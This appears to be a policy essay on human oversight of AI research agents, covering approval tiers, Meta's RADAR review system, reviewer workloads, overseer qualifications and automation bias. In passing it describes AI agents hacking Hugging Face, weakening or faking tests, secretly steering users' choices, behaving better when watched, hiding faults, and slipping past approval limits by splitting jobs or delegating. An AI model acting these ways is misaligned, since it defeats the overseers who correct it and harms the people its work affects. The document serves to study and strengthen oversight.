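For serious actions, monitoring an agent and intervening is a weak substitute for requiring approval in advance. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. That delay might be tolerable for a small experiment, but it would be much worse if the agent were changing the training process.

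People may also need to make some decisions even when an agent would make them well. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) puts research agendas in a separate tier, where AI systems can analyse and advise but the people in charge keep the authority to set and revise the goal. That authority is hard to enforce by approving actions one at a time, because an agent that sets the direction of research could favour model designs that are harder to monitor, or safety experiments that waste resources, and each experiment might look reasonable on its own.

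### Evidence from code review at Meta

The best evidence that tiers can work at scale comes from ordinary software development. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) describes RADAR, a system that decides which changes to Meta's code can go in without a person reading them. Meta built it because agents were producing code faster than people could review it. Changes per developer had risen 51% in a year, the average change had roughly doubled in length, and a falling share of changes got a review within 24 hours.

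RADAR first excludes certain kinds of change, such as those to open-source code. A machine-learning model then scores each remaining change by how likely it is to cause problems, mainly failures in the running service. Next, an AI reviewer reads the code and must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that it is safe. A change that fails any of these checks goes to a person. One exception is code from fully specified, rule-based tools, because Meta can approve the whole tool once instead of each change.

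Agents at Meta often work from stored instructions for one kind of job, such as deleting unused code. A set of instructions needs a 60-day record with no incidents and few reversals before changes made with it can skip human review. Even then, Meta limits how many changes each set can make per day. Changes made with instructions that have "test" in their name still need human review, to prevent agents from altering the testing system unsupervised.

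RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000 of them. The changes it reviewed were later reversed a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. When Meta relaxed the risk cut-off from the safest quarter of changes to the safest half, it saw no decline in safety.

The comparison favors RADAR because the system picks the safest changes and leaves the rest to people. Meta did not assign changes at random, so nobody knows how the same changes would have fared with human reviewers. Still, the low incident rate is good evidence that a company can identify many changes that don't need a person's attention. It is much weaker evidence about AI research, where feedback is slower. When Meta's service fails, engineers usually find out soon and can reverse the change. A flaw in a model's training may cause no visible failure for months,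 and a company that sees no incidents in that time could mistake this for evidence of safety and relax its rules.

### Extending autonomy as reliability is shown

Meta's gradual loosening is an example of an approach that now has wide support. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. According to Principle 10 of that report, people cannot approve every action in a long chain, so they should make decisions at defined points, which depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is. Other actions can get looser supervision, such as live monitoring or review in batches.

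Under Principle 10, a company can relax its approval requirements as agents prove reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". The company should base these decisions on data about the agents' performance. For example, an agent might at first need approval for every change to an evaluation, and later only for changes to evaluations that inform release decisions.

How far a clean record should relax approval requirements depends on why the agent has behaved well. If its mistakes are unintentional, a long clean record is good evidence that they are rare. But a misaligned agent that knew good behavior would earn it more freedom would also behave well until it had that freedom. The companion report's controls are for agents that malfunction or that someone has compromised or misused, and the report doesn't address agents that work as designed but pursue the wrong goals.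 A new model also has to be judged separately, because its predecessor's record may not carry over. A clean record therefore supports reviewing fewer bug fixes, but it is a poor reason to stop requiring approval for the next model.

### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposal

*How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026), published that December by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, sets out a more detailed plan for AI systems that improve themselves. Ginns, Preston and Murray would prefer not to rely on a moratorium, because it would need the agreement of every leading developer, and none is in sight, as well as a way to verify compliance.

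Before each project, human researchers would sort the actions they expect into risk tiers. Routine work could then proceed without waiting for approval. People would have to approve a written case before the research system did anything harder to reverse, such as changing how the next model is trained or tested. The system could act only through a gateway, ordinary software that permits approved operations and records everything the system does. Automated monitors would check the work and could freeze it at any time.

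Creating or promoting a successor model would always need human approval, however well the earlier work had gone. A person would therefore have to approve each new generation, even if agents had done all the research leading to it.

Most unusually, only a person on an external review panel could lift a freeze, so nobody inside the company, including its chief executive, could restart the work alone. This protects the decision from the people with the most to gain from continuing. It also makes false alarms expensive, since thousands of chips might sit idle until the panel responds, and that would give a company a reason to make its monitors less sensitive. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, there is still no consensus on which signals should trigger a pause, so a dispute over the monitors' settings seems likely.

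A machine can be allowed to freeze the work without a person's approval, although Pistillo and colleagues include shutdowns of agents and training runs among the decisions that a company might reserve for humans. A freeze is easy to reverse, and waiting for approval could do more harm than stopping by mistake. Deleting a model or abandoning a run for good is harder to undo, so a person should decide that.

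Ginns and colleagues have tested the structure only on paper, against five hypothetical incidents based on behaviour that AI systems have shown in experiments. It would have stopped three before they took effect. Such an exercise can reveal a missing safeguard, but it can't show how often the monitors would raise false alarms, how quickly the panel would answer, or whether the people approving written cases would understand them.

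### How many hours of review the tiers require

A company can estimate whether it has enough reviewers before adopting such a scheme:

weekly review hours = sum over tiers of (actions × share reviewed × hours per review × reviewers)

Take an invented company whose agents carry out 2,000 actions a week and whose qualified staff have 180 hours for review.

| Tier | Actions | Share reviewed | Time per review | Reviewers | Hours a week |
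|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1,900 | 5% | 10 minutes | 1 | 15.8 |
| Moderate | 90 | 100% | 30 minutes | 1 | 45.0 |
| Serious | 10 | 100% | 4 hours | 2 | 80.0 |
| Total | 2,000 | | | | 140.8 |

The company needs about 141 hours and has 39 to spare. More than half of the total goes to the ten serious actions, as it should. But each serious action takes eight hours of staff time, so five extra ones in a week would use up the spare hours. Pistillo and colleagues point out that a single incident could produce such a surge. If it generated 5,000 alerts and people could process only 50 a week, clearing the backlog would take about two years.

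Suppose the agents do eight times as much work, in line with the growth in Anthropic's code output, and the mix of actions stays the same. Review would then take about 1,127 hours a week, more than six times the reviewer time available. Ending routine sampling would save only 127 of those hours, and the serious actions alone would need 640.

If nobody decides what to cut back, the reviews will probably get shorter. To fit everything into 180 hours, each reviewer would have to spend 38 minutes on a serious action instead of four hours, and about a minute and a half on a routine one. The company could still report that two people had approved every serious change, so outsiders would see no difference.

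The company could instead hire more reviewers, but it would need more than six times as many hours from qualified reviewers. It could also slow the agents down. With its present staff and rules, it can supervise about 28% more work than at the start, so it would have to give up most of the eightfold increase. Slowing the agents is the only option here that keeps the original level of review without adding reviewers.

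The problem shrinks if the number of serious actions doesn't grow with the rest. This is plausible for large training runs, because a company's computing power is limited, and the company could cap training changes with a weekly quota. If the number of serious actions stays at ten, and the company reads only 1% of the routine actions and 20% of the moderate ones, review takes about 177 hours in total, which just fits the available time.

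The drawback is that nobody reads 576 of the 720 moderate changes each week. The smaller routine sample is also less likely to catch mistakes. If an agent makes the same mistake in 20 routine actions, a 5% sample has about a 64% chance of including at least one, compared with about 18% for a 1% sample. AI reviewers could read the rest if they are reliable enough. If they aren't, the company has to choose between less work and less oversight, and it should make that choice openly.

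### How tiers and gates fail

The simplest failure is to put an action in the wrong tier. Suppose 1% of the invented company's 1,900 routine weekly actions are actually serious. That makes 19 a week, almost twice as many as the company has labelled serious, and its 5% sample would include about one of them. Risk scores help but miss many harmful changes. Adams and colleagues illustrate their score with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents, so the other 40% go unflagged.

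Finer categories can reduce these errors, but somebody has to keep them up to date, and *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* warns that the classifier can itself become a burden. Reviewers can help by checking the tier of each sampled action as well as the work itself. When they find a serious action classified as routine, the company can move every similar action to a higher tier.

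Teams may also loosen the rules for themselves. Each organisation within Meta can set its own risk limits, and one has effectively switched off the risk score for changes made by automated tools, relying on the AI reviewer instead. That may be reasonable for ordinary software. In AI research, moving a category to a lower tier weakens oversight of everything in it, so it should count as a serious action. This is easy to overlook when listing serious actions. Pistillo and colleagues note that a catalogue of AI research tasks by Epoch AI, a research institute, includes committing large amounts of computing power but not relaxing the monitoring of agents.

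Many small steps can also add up to a large one. If experiments under 1,000 chip-hours need no approval, an agent can run 50 of them and use nearly 50,000. The agent may not be trying to evade the rule, since splitting a large job into small ones is often good engineering. An agent might also make 40 changes to the training data, each removing a few examples that look like noise, until the next model's data has almost no examples of a certain kind. Meta's daily limits would slow this accumulation but would not reveal it.

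To catch this, someone has to look at the total. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people study a system's behaviour over many tasks and redesign it if necessary. For research agents, systemic oversight could mean a cumulative computing budget for each project and a regular comparison of the training process with the last version that people approved. Comparing it only with yesterday's version would miss the drift. The budget also has to cover any agents that the first agent starts, or the first agent could avoid the limit by delegating.

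Company-wide averages can hide the same problem. Anthropic reported that no measured part of its research and development is fully autonomous. As Pistillo and colleagues point out, people could be involved in most projects while agents lead every task in one line of research. They suggest that companies report any such line of research separately. Requiring approval for every successor model gives people one more chance to catch what has built up, but they may have to review months of small changes at once, with little time to understand them.

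Finally, reviewers can end up approving everything. A high approval rate doesn't prove that they have stopped thinking, because the proposals may be good. But people are easily led by the agent that prepares their options. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, participants chose the option their agent was secretly promoting. Bodkin and colleagues found that human review comments have become much less frequent in open-source AI projects, which could be because the code is better or because reviewers are reading less of it. Approval fatigue, the habit of accepting requests by reflex, makes the problem of careless approval worse.

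A company can make refusal more realistic by asking for approval before it has booked the chips and announced a date, when saying no would disrupt little. It can also slip deliberately flawed proposals in among the real ones and count how many its approvers reject. If they approve the flawed proposals, adding more approval steps will not help.

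## What qualifies someone to oversee automated research

A rule that two qualified people must approve every serious change works only if the company can say who is qualified. Training alone is not enough, because someone can finish a course and still have no time to read the agents' work and no power to stop it. In March 2026, Gaube and colleagues listed "Who is qualified to perform this oversight?" among the basic questions that still need an answer.

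An overseer of automated research needs knowledge, which an examiner can test. They also need time, authority and access to the evidence. Only the employer can provide those, so somebody has to check that the job includes them as well as testing the person.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

A useful starting point comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a paper by computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that a person does this effectively if and only if they meet four conditions:

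- **Causal power:** they can change the system or its effects in a way that matters.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a response.
- **Self-control:** they can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes being able to pay attention.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests suitable weight.

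The first three conditions are also the paper's conditions for moral responsibility, so it summarises effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Each condition comes in degrees. The paper calls an overseer "effective" when they are effective enough for the context, and leaves open how much is enough.

A hypothetical researcher supervises 40 agents, each running different experiments for eight hours a day, and has a button that halts any agent. How much causal power the button gives the researcher depends on what it actually stops. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work. The researcher's button would be partly a pseudo-option if it stopped an agent but not the 12 training jobs that agent had launched. A button that stops everything it should is still a real option, even if using it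 has downsides.

Epistemic access is a much bigger problem. A researcher who spends an entire eight-hour day supervising 40 agents has 12 minutes for each, or 2.5% of the agent's running time. The researcher doesn't need perfect knowledge, and software can pick out the results that most need attention, but what the researcher knows is then limited by what the software selects. One researcher might manage 40 agents repeating a familiar experiment, but almost certainly not 40 working on different problems.

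The paper illustrates self-control with a person watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. A researcher overseeing 40 agents might have similarly dull stretches, then get five alerts at once. Telling the researcher to concentrate would not help much. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops and the psychology of work, links self-control to how stimulating the task is and how much autonomy the overseer has.

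The researcher's intentions may be good and still conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who has to prevent unfairness and also pick the best candidates. Similarly, our researcher has to catch bad experiments but also wants the experiments finished, perhaps because a promotion depends on them. This person can probably stop the agents, but will often not know when to, and has a reason not to check the experiments closely.

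The paper deliberately leaves competence out of the four conditions. A competent person is more likely to meet them, but a company can make an excellent researcher ineffective by assigning them 200 agents to oversee. The paper also lists 16 factors that help or hinder overseers. Training is the only one expected to help with all four conditions, though this expectation is based on reasoning rather than measurement. In Andrews's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economic researcher Johannes Walter notes that judges are highly trained in judging, but there is little literature on how to improve their judgement of AI advice.

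### Requirements that someone can check

The four conditions are too abstract for a job description, so the table breaks them into six requirements, with a suggested check for each.

| Requirement | Suggested check |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the research field | The overseer predicts what a proposed change will do, and explains why, before seeing the result |
| Knowledge of how agents fail | The overseer finds the faults in logs from past failures |
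| Access to the evidence | The overseer can open the code, data and full logs without asking the team under review |
| Time | The expected reviews fit into the hours left after other duties |
| Authority to stop the work | In an unannounced drill, the overseer halts a job and someone times how long everything takes to stop |
| Freedom from pressure to approve | The overseer's pay and promotion do not depend on the project, and earlier refusals did not harm anyone's career |

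The knowledge an overseer needs depends on what the oversight is for. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding aims: taking over when the AI system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it to get better results than either the human or the system would alone. Someone who can take over a crashed training run may not be able to spot a subtle flaw in the experiment's design.

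Few people know every part of AI research. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs to match the development team role for role, because it can't audit a role it lacks. Krywko quotes him on outside auditors in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, but Chiodo's point applies equally to overseers inside a company. For example, a specialist in training data shouldn't be the only person to approve a change to the reward.

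Knowing how agents fail is separate from knowing the field. A good statistician might never suspect that a program had faked its own test results. Krywko also reports an August 2026 study by the nonprofit lab Transluce, which found that leading models behave slightly differently depending on who the user appears to be, and that their answers tended to be more cautious with AI lab employees. Overseers need to know that if they question an agent from a staff account, they may see somewhat better behaviour than an ordinary user would.

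The best recent example concerning access is METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even if they averaged only a million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all. METR's team used AI to read them and spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits.

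Ottenheimer (2026), a critic of the investigation, points out in *METR DFIR Role* that METR's first two visits relied on 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. METR received the full set only on its third visit. The criticism is fair because a reviewer who sees only what the reviewed team has selected can't judge what the team overlooked. Handing over everything doesn't solve the problem either. Chiodo says that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

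When evaluators get access also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It recommends giving outside evaluators the same access as employees.

The time requirement sets a limit on how many agents one person can supervise:

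number of agents = minutes available for review ÷ (requests per agent × minutes per request)

If a researcher has six hours a day for review, and each agent makes two requests a day that take 15 minutes each, the researcher can supervise at most 12 agents (360 minutes ÷ 30). Supervising 40 would take 20 hours a day. A company can measure the review hours available, the requests per agent, and the time per request. The limit falls if agents start making more requests or harder ones.

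Overseers need to practice using their authority in drills, because written authority can be slow to take effect. The OpenAI run continued for two and a half hours after a person began reviewing it, though someone presumably had the right to stop it throughout. Lacking authority may also affect how people judge their own knowledge. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the outcome than those who had one.

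Rules that seem responsible can pressure overseers to approve work. Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers who must file a report whenever they override a system may stop overriding it when they think they can't explain their decision well. A company can avoid this by asking for the same written reasons for an approval as for a refusal. It could also let overseers pause work on a suspicion and explain fully later.

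### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act contains a less demanding version of this list. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those in medical devices or law enforcement, and it is doubtful that it reaches research inside an AI company. Article 14(4) requires the provider, meaning the developer, to supply the system in a way that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

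- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

Article 26(2) requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. An AI company that used its own agents would be both the supplier and the user, so under rules like these it could not blame another firm for supplying agents that nobody can monitor.

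In the four-condition scheme, the first three items in Article 14(4) mostly concern epistemic access and the last two concern causal power. Neither Article 14(4) nor Article 26(2) mentions conflicts of interest, and the "support" required by Article 26(2) includes time only if interpreted that way. The two provisions also set no exam, minimum experience or workload limit, and companies must decide for themselves what "competence" in Article 26(2) means. In a talk summarised in Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg asks when oversight is effective enough under the Act and how anyone could carry it out for more autonomous agents.

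### How three industries license people

The table compares the qualifications required in other industries for operators of US nuclear reactors, captains of US airliners, and the "qualified person" who must certify each batch of a medicine before a manufacturer can release it in the EU. The details are as of 2025 and come from Part 55 of the US nuclear regulations, the US federal aviation rules, and EU Directive 2001/83/EC with its manufacturing guidelines.

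| | Reactor operator | Airline captain | Qualified person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Written exam and operating test for a particular plant, plus a medical exam | Written and flight tests, at least 1,500 flying hours, a separate rating for each type of jet, and a medical exam | Normally at least four years of university study in a field such as pharmacy or chemistry, and two years' practical experience; no common EU exam |
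| Renewal | Licence lasts six years, with an operating test every year and a written exam at least every two | Certificate does not expire, but the captain needs regular checks and simulator training, typically every six to twelve months | No EU-wide expiry date, but guidelines expect continuous training |
| Power to refuse | Can shut down the reactor if its safety is in doubt | Can refuse to take off, and has final authority over the flight | Can refuse to certify a batch, which then cannot go on sale |

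The two American licences depend on recent practice as well as exams. A reactor operator who doesn't work a minimum number of shifts each quarter has to requalify before returning to the controls. An airline pilot needs three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. These rules exist because skills fade without practice, which is also a danger for researchers who leave their work to agents.

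The qualified person's job is closest to an approval gate, because the batch stays in the warehouse until that person approves it. An operator or a captain, by contrast, has to act to stop something already under way. Withholding release by default protects against an overseer who is busy, absent or uncertain, and a company could adopt the same default for training changes and new models without any new law.

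Qualified persons also have a narrower task than research overseers. They certify that a batch meets the law's requirements and matches a specification that regulators have already approved. An AI research experiment has no specification of the right result, since its purpose is to find something out. A company could still write specifications for parts of the work. For example, it could specify that a data filter may remove only duplicates, and a reviewer could then check the filter against that.

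### What carries over to AI research

Ginns and colleagues argue that governance in nuclear power, aviation and finance has always relied on three assumptions: that people can understand the work, that it moves at a pace they can follow, and that someone can answer for it. They think recursive self-improvement would undermine all three. Automated research today weakens the first two, the ones a licensing exam relies on.

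Engineers understand the physics of reactors well, and reactor operators practise faults that engineers have described in advance. Nobody has a comparable list of faults for a newly trained model. An examiner could test candidates on known failures, such as faked tests and half-finished tasks, but a candidate who had learned to spot all of them might miss a new one. Cornelia Kutterer, an AI researcher whom Andrews quotes, says of the EU rules that training overseers will be difficult when people can't understand how the technology reaches its decisions.

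The exam would also go out of date, because agents improve quickly. An overseer who passed in late 2025 would have learned about agents that often got stuck on open-ended tasks, but would now supervise agents that usually finish them and are wrong less often, perhaps in less obvious ways. Retesting every two years, as with the reactor operator's written exam, would be far too slow.

A more promising approach is to copy the pilot's type rating. A company could authorise a person to oversee one kind of research with one generation of agents, and require a new check when either changes. This would not have to be very expensive. If 50 overseers each spent 20 hours on retraining and checks six times a year, that would total 6,000 hours, or about three full-time jobs. The hard part is deciding what to test while the new model is still unfamiliar.

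Simulators carry over better than written exams. A company has full logs of agents' past mistakes, so it can replay a real incident and see whether the candidate notices the problem and stops the agent in time. It can also give candidates unfamiliar failures to test whether they can investigate a problem rather than recognise one from a list. Skills such as reading logs sceptically and designing a test that could prove an agent wrong should stay useful longer than facts about any one model.

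An outside body would also have to be able to withdraw the authorisation. The US regulator can suspend a reactor operator's licence, and EU countries can suspend a qualified person who faces disciplinary proceedings. If the company alone decides who qualifies, it can lower the standard when it runs short of reviewers. A licence based on the wrong tests would create the false assurance that Green found in policies on government algorithms, and the formal certificate would make that assurance more convincing.

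Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out criteria for outsiders who assess the company, but not for the employees who supervise research agents. Evaluators need expertise in testing advanced models, including how tests can go wrong, and they must be independent, which rules out holding equity in the company. AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from a group of 12 research organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, also concerns outsiders. Governments have started to require outside audits, but the profession is not ready. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) writes that the Illinois AI safety law describes a profession "that does not exist".

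### The shortage of people with skill and independence

A qualification helps only if enough people can obtain it. The evidence mostly concerns outside auditors, who need many of the same skills as overseers. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that there are too few auditors to staff a regime like one proposed in Massachusetts. That proposal would require yearly compliance audits and independent assessments of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, tells Irwin that very few people can answer the technical questions involved. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, thinks the problem is serious but "not … insurmountable".

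METR shows how small the field is. It had 35 staff in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report of a Business Insider interview with METR's founder, Beth Barnes. Barnes wants a team several times larger and says METR can raise the money but can't find the people. Anthropic has given employee-like access to six METR staff, who would be about a sixth of the 35. METR also works with OpenAI, Google and Meta. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR is one of four outside assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI in November, though with less access than employees have.

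A researcher who moves from an AI company to an auditor may keep the same base salary but still give up a lot of money in equity. METR's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* offers $286,000 to $503,000 a year, and Ottenheimer quotes another METR post, in cyberforensics, at $402,048 to $578,583. METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with those of top AI labs. But equity can be a large part of what an AI company pays, and a nonprofit has no shares to offer. An evaluator who held shares in Anthropic would also fail Anthropic's own test of independence.

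Requiring independence shrinks the pool of qualified overseers further. People learn how leading AI companies do research mainly by working at one, and Barnes herself came from OpenAI. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a "revolving door" between AI companies, evaluators and the charities that fund them. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also says the standard can't address an evaluator's fear of losing access after an unfavourable report.

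The most serious of these gaps seems to be that nobody has to disclose a pending job offer, even though one can tempt an auditor to favor the company. But excluding everyone who had recently worked at an AI company would rule out many of the people who could do the work. A better approach would be to ban evaluators from joining a company for a year or two after assessing it, and to pay them enough to accept the ban.

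Chiodo expects auditors who have a desk at the company they audit and go to staff drinks on Fridays to find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. The US nuclear regulator has the same problem with its resident inspectors, who work full time at power plants, and it limits how long an inspector can stay at one site. METR and its peers would need more people before they could rotate auditors this way.

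Companies will have to rely mostly on their own researchers to supervise agents day to day. These researchers have the skill but can't be independent of their employer. A company can still make them independent of the project by having researchers from one team review another team's agents, with a manager outside both teams deciding the reviewers' pay. The main drawback is probably that the company has to take some of its best people away from their own research.

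## Why qualified overseers miss errors and lose skill

A researcher who knows the field, has enough time and is free to say no can still approve a broken experiment. People who supervise machines had this problem long before AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained how it arises in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, and her argument is still the starting point for work on AI agents.

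Bainbridge, a psychologist, writes that designers automate whatever they know how to, often because they think the human operator is unreliable. This leaves the operator with the remaining tasks, mainly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, but after years of only watching, the same operator may overshoot and have to correct, as a beginner does. People usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, and then they need more skill than usual. They also need to know what the process has been doing. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, but someone responding to an alarm has no time for that.

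Watching is no easier, because after about half an hour even highly motivated people can no longer keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a log doesn't ensure attention either, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. Even a practiced, alert operator can't verify them in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge calls this checking an impossible task.

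She also suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once worked manually, and that later generations would not have those skills. AI companies may be in a similar position now, since their senior researchers learned the work by writing code and debugging experiments themselves.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more than a person can follow, so the person relies on summaries and approves the agent's requests. Approving requests gives little practice in the underlying work, so the person becomes worse at judging it and relies on the agent even more. This is a position paper with no new experiment, and much of its evidence concerns people who use AI for their own work, not people whose job is to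 oversee it. The two roles overlap for coding agents, because the person who wants the code usually also approves the agent's actions.

### More output than people can read

Lermen's estimate that agents could write 10,000 times as much as researchers can read assumes a very large number of agents. Reviewers have trouble at much lower volumes. In the open-source AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, the median regular contributor submitted about 6,300 lines of code in the first quarter of 2024 and 17,700 in the second quarter of 2026. At an assumed reading rate of 200 lines an hour, reviewing one such contributor's work took about 2.4 hours a week in 2024 and takes 6.8 now.

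People who can't read everything look for shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts usually work, but they fail when an agent departs from its plan or weakens a test to make it pass, which are the problems an overseer is supposed to catch.

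Some researchers at the leading companies say they have stopped reading code. Selsam, the OpenAI researcher who barely looks at it, also wrote that researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research done by models. A colleague who posts as roon wrote that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago, and that OpenAI staff now have little choice but to ask another copy of the model to read the first copy's output. At Anthropic, Boris Cherny, who created the coding agent Claude Code, said the company was approaching a stage where hundreds or thousands of agents run and people step in only for exceptions.

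Bodkin and colleagues quote all three. The three are individuals posting online, and their habits may not be typical. But no leading company publishes a measure of how well its staff understand what agents produce, so there is little other evidence from inside the companies.

### Code review in 224 organisations

Open-source projects leave a public record of who reviewed what. Bodkin and colleagues examined pull requests in 2,135 code repositories at 224 organisations. Pull requests are proposed changes that others can review before they enter the shared code. The study compared the period from October 2025 to June 2026 with the first quarter of 2024, when its methods detected no AI-written pull requests.

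They sorted the changes into three groups: those with traceable signs of AI use, those without, and those from 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. They defined the last group by volume alone, so it is not a measure of AI use.

| | AI-assisted | Other | High-volume accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | none detected | 77–78% | 44–55% |
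| Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | 71% | 79% | 20% |
| The same, weighted by contributor | 78% | 78% | 44% |
| Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | none detected | 3.96 | 1.4–2.2 |
| Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 | 1.44 | 1.82 | 0.80 |

Over the whole later period, people typically reviewed AI-assisted changes about 8 percentage points less often than other changes. This figure counts every change equally, so a few very busy projects can dominate it. The gap disappears when a review rate is calculated for each project and projects with more core contributors get more weight.

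An invented example shows how weighting projects by their number of contributors can remove a gap in review rates. Project A reviews 60% of its changes, whether or not they are AI-assisted, and merges 800 AI-assisted changes and 200 others. Project B reviews 90% of both kinds, and merges 200 AI-assisted changes and 800 others. Across all changes, people reviewed 66% of the AI-assisted ones and 84% of the others, although neither project treated the two kinds differently. If the projects have the same number of contributors, the weighted rate is 75% for both kinds. The real data look similar, which suggests that reviewers aren't simply letting AI-assisted code through with less scrutiny. Projects that merge a lot of it may review less of all their code.

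The same weighting removes most of the decline for high-volume accounts, whose weighted review rate was already only 37–45% in early 2024. Among projects active throughout the study, the unweighted rate for these accounts was still 44% in June 2026. Much of the apparent drop to 20% therefore seems to come from a shift in which projects produced the changes.

Comments on reviewed code fell more consistently. By June 2026, AI-assisted changes received 36% as many comments per 1,000 lines as changes with no detected AI use had received in early 2024. Other changes received 46% of that early-2024 rate. The similar decline in both groups may partly reflect AI use that the study could not detect. By the end, the study had found traces of AI use in about 17% of changes, which is a minimum because some tools leave no trace.

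The study's totals also allow a comparison per change instead of per line. Among changes without detected AI use, the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to 600, while comments per change fell by about a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.10. Longer changes therefore account for most of the decline in comments per line. AI-assisted changes averaged about 770 lines and also received about 1.1 comments each. Reviewers seem to be giving each change slightly less feedback than before, although the changes are much longer.

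Comments and reviews are only proxies for attention, though. A careful reader may find nothing to say, and someone can comment on a variable's name without reading the code closely. Comments may also be few because the code has improved, or because an AI reviewer caught the small faults before a person looked. The line counts include automatically generated files that nobody would normally read. Bodkin and colleagues use such measures only to decide where to look more closely in their proposed audits.

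### Automation bias

A reviewer who has already accepted the agent's conclusion can miss an error even after reading everything. Suppose an agent reports that a new data filter raised a model's test score by two points, and explains that the filter removed confusing examples. The reviewer finds this plausible and confirms that the code removes those examples. But the filter also let some of the test questions into the training data, which is why the score rose. A reviewer who had started by asking what could raise the score might have thought of that.

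The order in which people see information contributes to automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues describe an anchoring effect, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own. People also take fluent writing and the presence of citations as signs of accuracy. Expertise gives only partial protection, because experts over-rely on AI too, especially slightly outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer works in an unfamiliar language.

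A good record makes the bias stronger. Bainbridge observed that operators do not monitor a system effectively when it has worked acceptably for a long time. She also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. A research agent might do this by skipping data files that it can't open. The training run would continue normally while the model trained on less and less of the data. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". An agent that stopped at the first unreadable file would be more annoying but easier to supervise.

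A developer quoted in *Beyond the Commit* (2026), an interview study about AI coding assistants, said that if the code works, "then you just accept it". But research code can run without crashing and still produce a false result.

### Approval fatigue

Bainbridge's operators lost attention because almost nothing happened. Someone who approves an agent's requests has plenty to do, but nearly every request should be approved. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day, and one in 500 is harmful. If reading each request properly takes two minutes, reading them all takes three hours and 20 minutes a day. Clicking "approve" on each after five seconds takes about eight minutes.

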